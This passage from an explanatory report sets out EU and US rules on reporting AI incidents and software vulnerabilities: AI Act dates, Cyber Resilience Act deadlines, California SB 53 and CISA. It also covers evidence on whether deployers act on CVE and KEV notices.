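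These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. Systems on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed.

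The start date for providers' incident reports is less clear. The European Commission's *Article 73* requires these reports, and the 2026 regulation doesn't list that article among the postponed parts. But *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the same 2027 and 2028 dates for it. The later dates make practical sense because the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are also postponed. A provider that has a serious incident before those dates should get legal advice instead of relying on either start date.

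Article 73 also requires providers to tell the authorities before altering a system in ways that could affect a later investigation. Deployers of hosted models have a practical reason to save their own logs quickly, because the model that caused the incident may soon be unavailable.

Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents in products with digital elements sold in the EU, according to the *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Open-source stewards, organisations that support open-source projects, must also report to the extent that they are involved in developing a product. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) says more broadly that "all entities" must report, but ENISA doesn't list ordinary deployers.

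A manufacturer sends its report to a national computer security response team and to ENISA at the same time. cyberresilienceact.eu's *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) explains that the manufacturer has 24 hours to give the first warning, often before a patch exists. In exceptional cases, the national team may delay passing the report to its counterparts in other countries, according to the European Commission. Secrecy is reasonable because a collection of unfixed flaws would be valuable to attackers, but it also prevents deployers from using the reports.

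Another paragraph of the same article is useful to deployers because it requires the manufacturer to inform affected users and, where appropriate, all users, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman. It sets no fixed number of hours, so regulators may hear about an attack well before customers do.

According to Addleshaw Goddard, a customer's complaint can also start the manufacturer's 24-hour reporting period if it makes the manufacturer aware of an exploited flaw, and the duty to report continues after support for the product ends. A deployer that sees an attack should therefore tell its supplier in writing and record when it did so.

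The CRA covers software and hardware products, along with the remote services they need to function. It often won't cover a model that customers use only as a stand-alone online service. The law is therefore more likely to help a company that installs an AI tool than one that uses a hosted model.

| Duty | Who receives the information | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, instructions for use | Deployers | With the system | December 2027 or August 2028 |
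| AI Act, deployer's report of a serious incident | Provider, importer or distributor, and authorities | Immediately | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, provider's report of a serious incident | Authorities | Usually 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Unclear, probably the same dates |
| CRA, first warning of an exploited vulnerability | National response team and ENISA | 24 hours | 11 September 2026 |
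| CRA, notice to users | Affected users, sometimes all users | No fixed number of hours | 11 September 2026 |

### US rules and sharing bodies

US deployers have less to rely on. CISA's June 2026 directive binds only federal civilian agencies and doesn't require suppliers to warn private customers. The 2025 US AI Action Plan is a policy document and doesn't itself bind companies, although Longpre and colleagues name it among the frameworks that are beginning to mandate incident reports. The plan proposed a centre for sharing information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure, which could eventually help deployers in those sectors.

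California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The act exempts these reports from public records requests, so a company in California that uses one of these models might not learn of a report about that model. For most US deployers, supplier contracts and public sources such as KEV are still the practical ways to find out about problems.

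### Do deployers act on the information?

At the October 2025 workshop, the presenters on severity scores said that organisations use the basic CVSS score from the original record without adding information such as SSVC values, and participants agreed that this was a problem. If they are right, many deployers ignore their own circumstances when they judge a flaw. This evidence is indirect, though, because most of the people in the room produced CVE records and were giving their impression of their customers.

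The attendees' priorities may be part of the difficulty. They ranked nine kinds of information that every CVE record should contain, and put mitigation guidance eighth and confirmation of exploitation last, although a deployer deciding whether to switch off an AI tool would want both.

Comments from the July 2026 forum suggest that many security teams are too busy for careful reviews. Participants described missed deadlines for fixes and trouble setting priorities, and several said the volume of reports forced them to fix first and evaluate later. Fixing first can work when there is a patch to install, but it is a poor way to decide whether an agent should keep its access to customer files, because someone has to weigh what the access is worth. The forum's published questions covered workload and changes to the CVE Program, but not whether anyone had narrowed or withdrawn an AI deployment.

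The number of publicly visible Langflow servers rose after the KEV listing, which is weak evidence that the listing did not persuade people to keep the tool off the public internet. The rise doesn't prove that the new servers' owners ignored the warning, because many of the servers may have been running the fixed version.

A better study would follow a group of deployers and record which notices reached them, how long each review took, and whether anyone changed the agent's access afterwards. A company can do a small version of this by choosing ten past notices about products it uses, then checking whether each one reached the person responsible and what that person did.
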